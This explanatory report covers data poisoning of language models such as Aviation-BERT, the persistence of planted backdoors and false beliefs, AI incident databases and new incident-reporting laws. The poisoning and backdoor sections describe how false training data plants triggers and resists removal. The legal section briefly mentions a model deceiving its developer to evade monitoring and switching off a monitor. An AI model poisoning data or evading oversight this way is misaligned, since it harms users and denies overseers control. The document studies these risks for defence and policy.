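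The 250-document result does not carry over to this model. All 250 poisoned documents linked gibberish to the same phrase, and hardly any other text contained that phrase, so nothing in the clean data contradicted the link. False reports about flights would use ordinary words and compete with thousands of true reports. They would also differ from one another unless one person wrote them to a pattern, which NASA's analysts might notice when choosing which reports to publish.

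The models also do different work. Aviation-BERT predicts missing words and turns text into numbers for other software, such as a program that labels reports, but it does not write advice. A false association would have to persist through further training for labelling before it could affect anyone.

Finally, the number of poisoned examples needed is not always 250. Souly and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, could shift the number needed in fine-tuning from 20 to 90. The number for Aviation-BERT could be lower than 250 or much higher.

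An aviation corpus is in one respect more exposed than the web, because less may be filtered out of it. Graf and colleagues estimate that a planted comment would reach a training set through only about 0.13 per cent of web pages, because few pages accept comments and software filters out most of those that do. To get 250 comments through, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Chandra and colleagues removed only duplicates and texts shorter than 70 characters from their aviation corpus, so a false report that NASA had published would almost certainly reach the model.

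Their test data would not expose the problem either. They set aside 15 per cent of the texts at random to evaluate the model. If each of 250 false reports supplied one text, about 37 would end up in the test set, and a model that had learned the false pattern would probably score better on them than a model that had not. To test this directly, someone would have to plant false reports in a copy of the ASRS data, retrain the model and compare its labels with the original model's.

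### Synthetic incident reports

Some developers add false reports to training data on purpose. Serious accidents are rare, so a model that learns to classify reports has few examples of the events that matter most. In *An Efficient Dual-Agent Framework for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Aviation Safety Reports*, Jing, Bhanpato and colleagues propose adding examples written by a language model. They acknowledge that such reports may contain invented technical details, and that having experts check them all would be too expensive.

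Their solution is to have one language model write each report and another grade it. The overall score is

Q = 0.4 T + 0.3 S + 0.3 L

where T stands for technical accuracy, S for compliance with the ASRS format and L for relevance to the intended type of incident. Each part ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. A report with the lowest possible technical score and full marks for the rest gets 0.54, more than a report that is average in every respect, which gets 0.5. Good form can therefore make up for bad engineering.

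The writer and the grader are also both copies of Mistral-7B, an open model. If that model is wrong about how a hydraulic system works, the writer may put the mistake in a report and the grader may approve it. The grader's approval is therefore weak evidence that a report is accurate.

Mixing synthetic with real reports also changes the proportion of reports about each type of incident. Suppose a database has 10,000 real reports, 50 of which (0.5 per cent) concern a rare engine failure, and a developer adds 950 synthetic reports of that failure. The failure now accounts for 1,000 of 10,950 reports, or 9.1 per cent. A classifier may get better at recognising the failure, as intended, but a model that estimates the failure's likelihood would overstate it about 18-fold. If the writer worked from a few of the 50 real reports, the 950 synthetic ones repeat those reports' account of the cause and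 add no new evidence.

In the number-list experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a trait passed from one model to another through text that showed no sign of it, so even an expert who read every synthetic report might find nothing wrong. This transfer requires both models to start from the same original. A copy of Mistral-7B trained on these reports would meet that condition, but Aviation-BERT would not.

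A synthetic report that loses its label becomes a fabricated report. If it gets into the incident database itself, a signal-detection algorithm will count it and a retrieval assistant may quote it as a real incident.

### Why deleting a report does not change the model

Training proceeds in many small steps. At step t, the software calculates a direction g(t) that would increase the model's error on the current batch of text, and moves the parameters θ a short distance the other way:

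θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(t)

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose the model trains on a false report at step 1,000. The report shifts the parameters slightly, so the software calculates every later step from slightly different values. Even if an engineer had saved that adjustment and subtracted it at the end, its influence on the later steps would remain.

Retraining without the false report is the dependable remedy. The developer returns to a version of the model from before it was trained on the report and repeats the training without it. For Aviation-BERT, that version would be BERT-Base. The time needed depends on the model's size. Graf and colleagues needed about nine hours on four multi-chip servers for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and Aviation-BERT has less than a tenth as many. Retraining the largest general models over one report is not feasible. Retraining also does not remove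 or correct synthetic reports that the model wrote before it was retrained.

Further training on clean text can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the effect faded slowly as they continued training on clean data. Training on two thousand examples of German questions answered in English brought it close to zero. But those examples targeted the exact behaviour the team had planted, so a developer who doesn't know about the backdoor cannot write them.

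Further training on clean text was less effective against false beliefs. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false claims about capitals, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and then continued training on text that did not mention the countries concerned. During this further training, the number of prompts that drew a false answer rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Training models on the correct facts repaired their answers but not always the decisions based on them. Tian and Rizoiu devised a game in which a model answers seven yes-or-no questions about a country's capital, and a fixed rule uses the answers to choose one of eight cities. Models that had learned false capitals in place of true ones and were then corrected favoured the right capital in at least 96 per cent of direct comparisons, but in the game they reached it only 10.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance.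 Models given the same correction but no false training reached it 88.4 per cent of the time.

The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones. After correction, models trained on both chose the right city 82.7 per cent of the time. An incident database is more like this case, because a fabricated report is usually added to the genuine ones rather than replacing them.

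Unlearning methods try to get the result of retraining with less computation, often through extra training that makes the unwanted text less likely while preserving performance on everything else. Churina and colleagues intervened more directly in the model's internal layers, which reversed at most 56.8 per cent of the flipped answers. Success is also hard to confirm. In the capitals experiment, a developer who only asked the corrected models for the capital would have wrongly concluded that the false training had left no trace.

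Removing reports cannot correct a model's skewed estimate of how common an event is. If pilots report only 5 per cent of fatigue episodes, developers need either more of those reports or an outside estimate of how common fatigue is, which they can use to give the existing reports more weight.

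## The AI Incident Database and the OECD incident monitor

The two best-known AI incident databases take most of their material from news stories. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which volunteers and editors compile. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which software compiles. In spring 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The monitor also held 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

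Both rely on the press because companies involved in incidents have reasons to stay quiet and seldom report them publicly. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies that provided or used the systems, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

### From submission to incident record

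In the AIID, a report is a source document, such as a news article, and an incident is the event it describes. In one incident, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. Russo and colleagues reproduce two articles about it. One headline mentions 54 workers, which includes everyone who needed treatment, and the other mentions 24, which includes only those who went to hospital. The AIID attaches both articles to the same incident, so software that counted reports would count the accident twice.

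Anyone can submit a report to the AIID. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and 934 from an unknown number of anonymous people. Mengesha and colleagues learned from the AIID's correspondence that most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some use keyword alerts, language models or machine translation to find more.

Editors then decide what to do with each submission. Their current rules come from Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. An editor first searches for an existing incident about the same event. If there is one, the new report joins it, and so does any later article about a lawsuit, recall or apology. Otherwise the editor asks five questions:

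1. Did a specific event happen, rather than a general risk or trend?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Did the event harm someone or something, or nearly do so, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, the editor considers whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company collects staff data to train a model and then leaks it through ordinary access-control mistakes, it probably would have, so the editor excludes the leak. A near miss counts only if something other than the system's own safeguards prevented the harm. For example, a robot's dangerous movement counts if a worker has to cut the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors can file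 a danger that has not yet harmed anyone as an "issue" instead of an incident.

The guide also ranks sources for a new incident. Editors should prefer a public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing or recall notice, then independent reporting with clear sourcing, then specialised or local coverage with facts found nowhere else. A first-hand social media post ranks last, for use when it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. Even the top-ranked sources need care because, as Atherton and McGregor point out, an institution's own document can be authoritative about what the institution did while still being written to protect it from blame.

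### Allegations and forged evidence

The AIID records what sources allege and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim", which editors reflect in their wording. If a claim comes from a pending lawsuit, the title needs a word such as "allegedly". If a company admits the event, the title can state it directly, though any disputed cause remains an allegation. The title can also state a formal finding by a court or regulator as fact, but a settlement without an admission does not change the wording.

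*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists an incident titled "Eightfold AI Hiring Tools Allegedly Secretly Scored Job Applicants for Employers". The word "Allegedly" may be the only sign that the claim is unproven. If a model developer reduces the entry to a table row with a company, a product and a type of harm, a model trained on the table will learn an accusation as a fact. The database's column names refer to the "alleged" developer, deployer and harmed parties, which guards against this if the model developer keeps those names.

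If later reporting undermines a core premise of a record, for instance by showing that a forensic report was forged, editors must stop adding the material or revise the record to show the doubt. If nothing still supports the involvement of AI, they may reclassify the record or remove it. These corrections appear on the live website, but the AIID also publishes snapshots for download. Russo and colleagues used one from October 2024, which will still contain any mistakes that editors have corrected since.

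### Events that do not fit one record

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes several events that were hard to record. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The AIID records the whole scandal as one incident. If editors had counted each family separately, incidents from this one algorithm could have outnumbered all others in the database.

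Car crashes raise a similar problem because reports of investigations into them often lack the details needed to tell the crashes apart. One AIID incident therefore concerns a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. For a long disinformation campaign, by contrast, the 2026 guide allows one incident for the campaign and another for a notable fake within it, and the same article may support both.

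Another case concerned claims that YouTube's recommendations had disproportionately shown election-fraud videos to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues could not say whether this had harmed any particular viewer, but the AIID recorded it as an incident because of the possible harm to society. Under the 2026 guide, editors should treat a purely statistical disparity as an issue if no source identifies specific events. A similar finding today might not count as an incident, so a researcher could mistake the rule change for a decline in this type of harm.

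Some facts are missing from public sources, such as how a company configured its system. Others are lost for good, for instance because nobody kept the logs. One scheme researchers have used to label AIID incidents therefore marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". A model trained on the causes without those marks would learn experts' guesses as established causes.

### How the OECD monitor processes the news

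The OECD monitor starts with Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the groups tagged with AI topics. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out what happens next:

1. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
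2. The models repeat this for each article, and the most common label wins. If two of an event's three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
3. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three articles by different outlets, favouring those that rank highly in their countries. It also fills in details such as the country, severity and type of harm.
4. Software uses embeddings to find the ten existing summaries closest to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether any of them belong together.

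The methodology includes no human review and gives no accuracy figure. It gives two different figures for the output, about 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD says it does not independently verify the articles. The models are also old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

A vote among articles is a weak check if several outlets have reprinted the same agency story, just as 15 antivirus verdicts may come from one company. Late corrections are another problem. The monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become separate events. The model writes the summary when the event enters the monitor, so if a newspaper corrects its story a week later, the summary may stay unchanged and the correction may appear as a new event.

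An earlier version of the monitor wrongly labelled an incident as Slovenian. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, who helped to build the monitor, searched it for incidents in Slovenia and found two (*Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, 2024). One was about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions, and its only connection to Slovenia was that an article had compared Microsoft's electricity use with the country's. The paper left checks on whether reported incidents were true, including manual checks, as future work. The OECD has since replaced the classification method.

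The OECD entry *HHS Develops AI Tool to Analyze Vaccine Injury Claims, Raising Misinformation Concerns* covers the US health department's planned tool for finding patterns in vaccine injury reports. A model generated the summary, the "hazard" label and the reasons for the label, which were that the tool had not been deployed but "could plausibly lead to harm if its outputs are misused". The label follows the OECD's definition, but almost any planned AI system could cause harm if misused. The entry also leaves out the tool's possible benefits. An AIID editor would probably file the story as an issue at most, since no event had occurred.

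The OECD monitor includes a general exposé, *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, about a covert trade in planting false data in AI models. The monitor's model labelled it an incident because the attacks "have already caused or are causing harms". But neither the summary nor the model's reasons identify a particular attack, victim or date, so the story would fail the AIID's first question. By contrast, *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset that a language model extracted from news, counts an article as an incident only if it gives enough detail about who was involved, which system, when and where, and what happened. Otherwise the article goes into a separate category for discussion.

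### What the press leaves out

Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and anything reported in English. They expect it to miss harms to marginalised groups, harms inside private organisations, and harms that look like ordinary administration. The bias towards English affects even common crimes such as deepfake scams. The AI Incident Database (2026) notes that these scams often imitate someone local people trust, so the details tend to appear in the local press.

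Mengesha and colleagues list six conditions for an event to enter such a database. Someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the database must pick up the report and consider it in scope. Suppose a fatal robotaxi crash has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each condition, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes has a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying the six chances gives the crash a 53 per cent chance of being included (0.9⁶) and the credit-scoring case 1.6 per cent (0.5⁶). If the two kinds of harm were equally common, the database would contain 34 times as many crashes as credit-scoring cases.

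The database also reflects what its editors choose to research. The AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and at least 15 of them concerned Kosovo, a country of under two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated election videos there and searched back through the local press. His search produced a useful record of events that the international press had mostly ignored, but a model that used the list to estimate where AI does most harm would rank Kosovo far too high.

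Nobody has measured the overall size of these biases. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares how outlets in different countries and with different political leanings cover AI risks. This can show that coverage varies, but not how much harm goes unreported. AI harms in general have no equivalent of the patient records that Westbrook and colleagues audited.

### Why more incidents need not mean more danger

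The number of recorded incidents depends on how often people use AI, how often each use causes harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
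| The same, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Cases in the AIID, as a language model counted them | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | Over 5,000 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful share of those conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

A model that treated the OECD entries as a risk rate would estimate that chatbots had become almost ten times as dangerous. By the last row, a conversation about self-harm was a little over half as likely to be harmful, even though the total number of harmful conversations grew. The large jump in the AIID count came mainly from two entries that the language model had turned into thousands of cases. One covered an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other covered an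 assessment of harmful chatbot characters.

The estimates in the lower half of the table are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and the failure rates come from deliberately challenging conversations, so the true shares were probably lower in both years. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59 per cent probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10 per cent probability that both rose. In the remaining cases the trend was too uncertain to classify.

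Totals can also change when a database's operators revise older entries. The OECD monitor had 12,883 incidents and hazards at the end of August 2024 and 14,530 in spring 2026, an increase of 1,647. Even at ten new entries a day, it should have gained more than 5,000 after the new method started in November 2024. The OECD has been reprocessing older entries with that method, which probably removed thousands of them.

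Measuring shares of coverage avoids some of these problems but creates another. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share. A surge of stories about deepfakes would lower every other theme's share, much as a large number of reports about one vaccine can mask signals about others.

### Matching reports to incidents automatically

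Russo and colleagues tested whether software could find the incident to which a new AIID report belongs. They used 3,805 reports about 815 incidents, and set aside 475 reports for the final test. The software compared the embedding of each report, a, with that of each incident, b, and ranked the incidents by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Dividing by the lengths of the two lists means only their direction matters. The embedding model ranked the correct incident among the top three for 98.2 per cent of the test reports, compared with 58.4 per cent for a standard keyword search. With titles alone, the embedding model's figure was 77.2 per cent.

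The test was easier than an editor's job, because every report belonged to an incident already in the database. The software never had to identify a new event, and a ranking always puts an existing incident first, even when the report describes a new one. Incidents also averaged between four and five reports each, so the model had probably trained on other articles about many of the test events. When the team added training data in chronological order, top-three accuracy started at 92.1 per cent, fell as low as 88.3 and ended at 95.3. The team offers the method as an aid to editors and has not yet tried it in the AIID's daily work.

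Merging reports of two different accidents can do more damage than failing to merge reports of the same one. Suppose two robotaxis of the same make hit pedestrians in the same city a week apart. The articles will be very similar, and if software merges them, the second accident disappears from the count. Failing to merge two articles about one accident leaves a duplicate that someone can find later. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore instructed their language model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain.

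### AI-written records of AI-written news

One AI system may now write a news story, another may turn it into an incident record, and a third may analyse the record. Each step has documented examples.

Atherton's list includes an incident in which NewsBreak, a news app, reportedly published AI-assisted articles with false local information. Another concerns a report by the accounting firm KPMG that allegedly contained inaccurate case studies of AI agents. AI tools' mistakes can also lead editors to record AI incidents that never happened. For example, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, reportedly classified a genuine video of Israel's prime minister as a deepfake. The AIID's guide warns that a detection tool's output may not be enough evidence to call something AI-generated.

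AI models write every summary in the OECD monitor. AIID editors may use AI tools too, but they must open the source behind any quotation, date or link that a tool supplies. The rule seems necessary, since the AIID guide's example of a link with unnecessary tracking code came from ChatGPT.

Allmendinger and colleagues provide the clearest example of the third step. They pooled the AIID, the OECD monitor and another database into 9,001 incidents. For OECD events that the other databases did not cover, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 decided whether the summary described real harm from AI. Another company's model had written those summaries. Claude then labelled each incident using the full record and the linked articles, and had to support every label with an exact quotation.

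The team compared Claude's labels with a person's on 100 incidents, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.92, where 1 means perfect agreement, which suggests that Claude labelled the material much as a person would. This score does not show that the news stories were true. The check also covered only incidents in the final dataset, so it could not reveal real incidents that Claude had wrongly discarded.

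MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a similar project, which classifies incidents by type of risk and rates their severity. According to TIME, the project's AI-driven method has not yet been fully validated.

Findings from a database can also return to the news. An AIID analysis described deepfake fraud as a default business model, and The Guardian reported on it in February 2026. People wrote both the analysis and the article, so this example shows only that findings can reach the news this way.

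Nobody has traced a false story through the complete loop, so the loop remains conjecture. For example, an invented robotaxi crash might appear on an AI-written news site, enter the OECD monitor after other outlets repeated it, and then add to a researcher's total, which a newspaper could quote. Each repetition would look like confirmation, as happened when several security organisations listed the same invented SQLite flaws. Requiring exact quotations would not prevent this, because the quotations could come from the false article.

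There is also no publicly documented case of a hoax or a coordinated campaign of submissions getting into either database, or of editors withdrawing an incident because its source was retracted. The AIID's guide mentions a forged forensic report only as an example of what could go wrong. A successful hoax would not be public knowledge, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. In the nearest documented case, someone in St. Petersburg, Florida, used a ChatGPT image of a nonexistent homeless man in false reports of burglary and sexual battery. The false reports did not target a database, and the AIID accurately lists the case as an incident.

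Strategic filing would be harder to notice than a hoax, because a contributor who submitted only genuine failures of one company's products would pass the five-question test every time. Editors could see the pattern only if the contributor used a name. The 123 named contributors sent 84 per cent of all submissions to the AIID, so a few people's interests can shape what it contains. Outsiders cannot yet submit incidents directly to the OECD monitor, though the OECD is developing a way to let them.

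## Laws that require AI incident reports

The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor depend on press coverage because companies seldom report their own AI failures. Several governments have passed laws that require some of these reports. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU's main reporting duty starts in December 2027. A US federal bill, H.R. 9333, would set up a voluntary reporting programme instead.

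Under the state laws, officials will learn about some events that journalists cannot discover, but the laws will not create a shared incident database. California and New York will keep the reports confidential and publish only anonymized, aggregated data. Anyone training an AI system on public data will still have to use incidents that the press found or companies chose to publish.

### Who must report, and what counts

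**The EU AI Act.** Article 73 applies to providers, the companies that put an AI system on the market, if the system is "high-risk". This category covers uses such as hiring, education and border control, as well as AI in some regulated products. A provider must report a serious incident, which means that the system directly or indirectly led to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
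- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Reports go to the market surveillance authority, a product regulator, in the country where the incident occurred. A July 2026 amendment, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sends some reports to the EU's AI Office instead, mainly when one company made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it.

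For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because device makers already report deaths and injuries under other EU rules. An algorithm that counted Article 73 reports would therefore find almost no deaths from medical AI, even if there were many.

The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka. The duty seems to have been delayed indirectly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it has nothing to apply to until those rules define which systems are high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the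 delay partly to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready.

The European Commission's guidance is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025), and Latvijas Banka still listed it as a draft in August 2026. The draft covers how to judge whether the AI caused the incident and when a provider counts as aware of it, the two points where a company reluctant to report has the most room to argue.

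**California and New York.** The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a reportable incident in almost identical words. Both apply to frontier developers, which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must report any of four events:

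- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (its parameters) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws define this as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, because a model helped to make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped control.
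- The developer loses control of a model, and someone is killed or injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the last can apply when nobody has been harmed. A chatbot that encouraged one person's suicide would probably fall outside all four.

Three members of the House of Representatives introduced **H.R. 9333**, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on 18 June. It would have NIST, the US standards agency, run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as a condition or behaviour that lets an AI system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone was harmed. NIST would set up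 a national database of flaws or adapt an existing one. For incidents, NIST would only bring interested groups together to consider a voluntary process.

Saxena reported on 17 September 2026 that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). H.R. 9333 will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

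### Deadlines, access and penalties

| | EU, Article 73 | California | New York | H.R. 9333 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for major infrastructure disruption | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | None |
| Who may read reports | National authorities, the Commission and the AI Office | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass them to other state bodies and the federal government | An office in the Department of Financial Services, which may pass them to other government bodies | Undecided |
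| What the public gets | Article 73 requires no publication | Anonymous, combined information each year from 2027 | The same, from 2028 | Undecided; the database may be public |
| Maximum penalty | Member states set it; the AI Office can fine companies it supervises €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |

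Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests. They also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their own models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Both states' penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but neither law sets a fine for those that don't.

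The annual summaries will be hard to combine. If California and New York each describe two incidents, readers may be unable to tell from the anonymous summaries whether they are the same two.

### Wei and Heim's seven choices

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) studies nine US industries and identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who files and receives reports, which type of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters can be anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

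The goal of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems combine learning with accountability, because the two goals conflict in hospitals and in other industries. The state laws lean towards accountability, since each state's attorney general can sue companies that fail to report. H.R. 9333 leans towards learning and gives the work to NIST, which does not regulate AI companies. This resembles the arrangement in aviation, where reports go to NASA instead of the regulator.

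How close to harm an incident must come before it has to be reported matters most to anyone who wants to train a model on the reports. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. If AI incidents were distributed similarly, laws limited to major harm would collect reports of fewer than one in a hundred. That may be too few for a model to learn how emergencies begin, even if it is enough to alert the government to one.

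After reporting an incident, an EU provider must investigate it, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause. The state laws contain no similar rule, so a developer could retrain the model before anyone else examined it.

In California, some employees can report dangers that their employer does not. Large developers must let staff who handle critical safety risks raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and no frontier developer may punish those staff for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. The public cannot request the staff's reports to the authorities, as is also the case with the incident reports.

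### How companies might shape their reports

A company that must report an incident can still influence what the authority learns. Some of the likely methods have precedents in other sectors, while others are predicted from the wording of the laws.

| Behaviour | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Reading the trigger narrowly | Documented among car makers and companies with data breaches |
| Defensive wording | Documented among car makers |
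| Late filing | Prediction |
| Flooding the authority with trivia | Overload documented in software security; deliberate flooding by AI companies is a prediction |
| Reports against a rival | Sabotage with planted files documented in the antivirus industry, though nobody proved who did it; prediction for AI |

Wei and Heim write that when a US safety regulator's demands for information about defects were unclear, some car makers denied that a defect existed or that it affected safety. One of them later recalled cars for the same problem. Others answered in misleading and confusing language.

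The second example is state laws on data breaches. Some states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, so companies did not report it even when the thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

The fourth trigger in the AI laws is similarly open to dispute. A developer can accept that a model switched off a monitor but deny that it used deception or that the risk of catastrophe materially increased. If lawyers at several companies reach the same conclusion, officials will receive no reports of this kind, and a model trained on the files would treat such behaviour as extremely rare.

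A company can most easily file late where the deadline depends on its own conclusion. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, which could encourage a company to keep investigating without deciding whether the event qualifies. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. The EU deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so the provider cannot extend it by taking longer to establish the cause. California and New York require the report to give the date of the incident but not the date of discovery, so an analyst could not tell from that date alone whether a report was late.

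Defensive wording could be a bigger problem for AI systems than for officials, who can call the company and ask what a vague sentence means. A language model trained on the narratives would learn their wording, as happened when researchers trained one on posts that misreported criminal charges as arson arrests. If every developer attributes its incidents to "unexpected user behaviour", the model may learn that users cause them.

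The narrow triggers make it difficult for developers to flood the state offices with reports. Members of the public can also submit reports, but officials have to review only those from developers. The system under H.R. 9333 would be easier to flood, because almost any unwanted chatbot answer violates somebody's implicit policy. Wei and Heim warn that product complaints can overwhelm a system for reporting flaws. NIST already has a backlog in its National Vulnerability Database, where the invented SQLite flaws appeared. *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, nevertheless presents this database as an authoritative resource.

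The state laws do little to discourage false reports about a rival. An employee of one AI company could use the public channel to file a false report about another's model. The ban on misleading statements would not apply, because it covers only what a developer says about its own models and how it manages their risks. The lie might break other laws, and the office could ask the accused company for its account. The risk would be greater in an open database of flaws, where a false entry could spread to other databases before anyone checked it.

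### McGregor's argument about lawsuits

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, expected companies and governments to share incident data with it and with one another. Eight years after he began the work, they mostly have not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), he says the law is largely why companies don't share their data.

To win damages for a defective product, a person has to show harm, and an incident record documents harm. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand the other's documents during discovery, so a plaintiff could obtain the company's own explanation of what went wrong. A thorough, honest record is the most useful for safety but also the most useful to the plaintiff, which gives the companies that best understand AI failures the strongest reason not to write them down.

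McGregor's main example is a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction. About two thousand similar lawsuits were pending at the time. He notes that many companies still collect complaints and reports of bugs and model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without describing anything as harm.

He advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. He argues that governments should begin with security incidents, because they have decades of experience sharing information about software flaws and few people object to it. Records of harm are harder to collect because they can increase the liability of powerful companies. He welcomes H.R. 9333 as a voluntary start that could later expand to safety.

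Aviation supports part of this argument, since pilots began reporting in large numbers only after a body with no power to punish them took over collecting the reports. But voluntary reporting has also failed. US railways have a confidential system modelled on aviation's and also run by NASA, yet Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those later left because they considered it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener to take part, given how reluctant they have been to share information about their models and training data.

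Mandatory reporting has produced results in other fields. In research that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10 per cent, possibly because companies became more careful. By one estimate, manufacturers submit 90 per cent of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to.

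McGregor's point about discovery is a reason to restrict how others can use a report. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June 2026, would do this while also making reports mandatory. Developers that the Commerce Department designates would have seven days to report, with penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. Nobody could obtain the report through discovery or use it as evidence against the developer in court. Governments could not use it to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a danger.

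The *AI Incident Reporting Act* protects only the reports and documents created solely to prepare them, so an engineer's ordinary notes on the same failure would remain open to discovery. A cautious company might put its full explanation in the confidential report and record little in its engineering notes, leaving its own staff with less to learn from. The state laws offer less protection. They block public-records requests, but their reporting rules don't stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's copy of a report.

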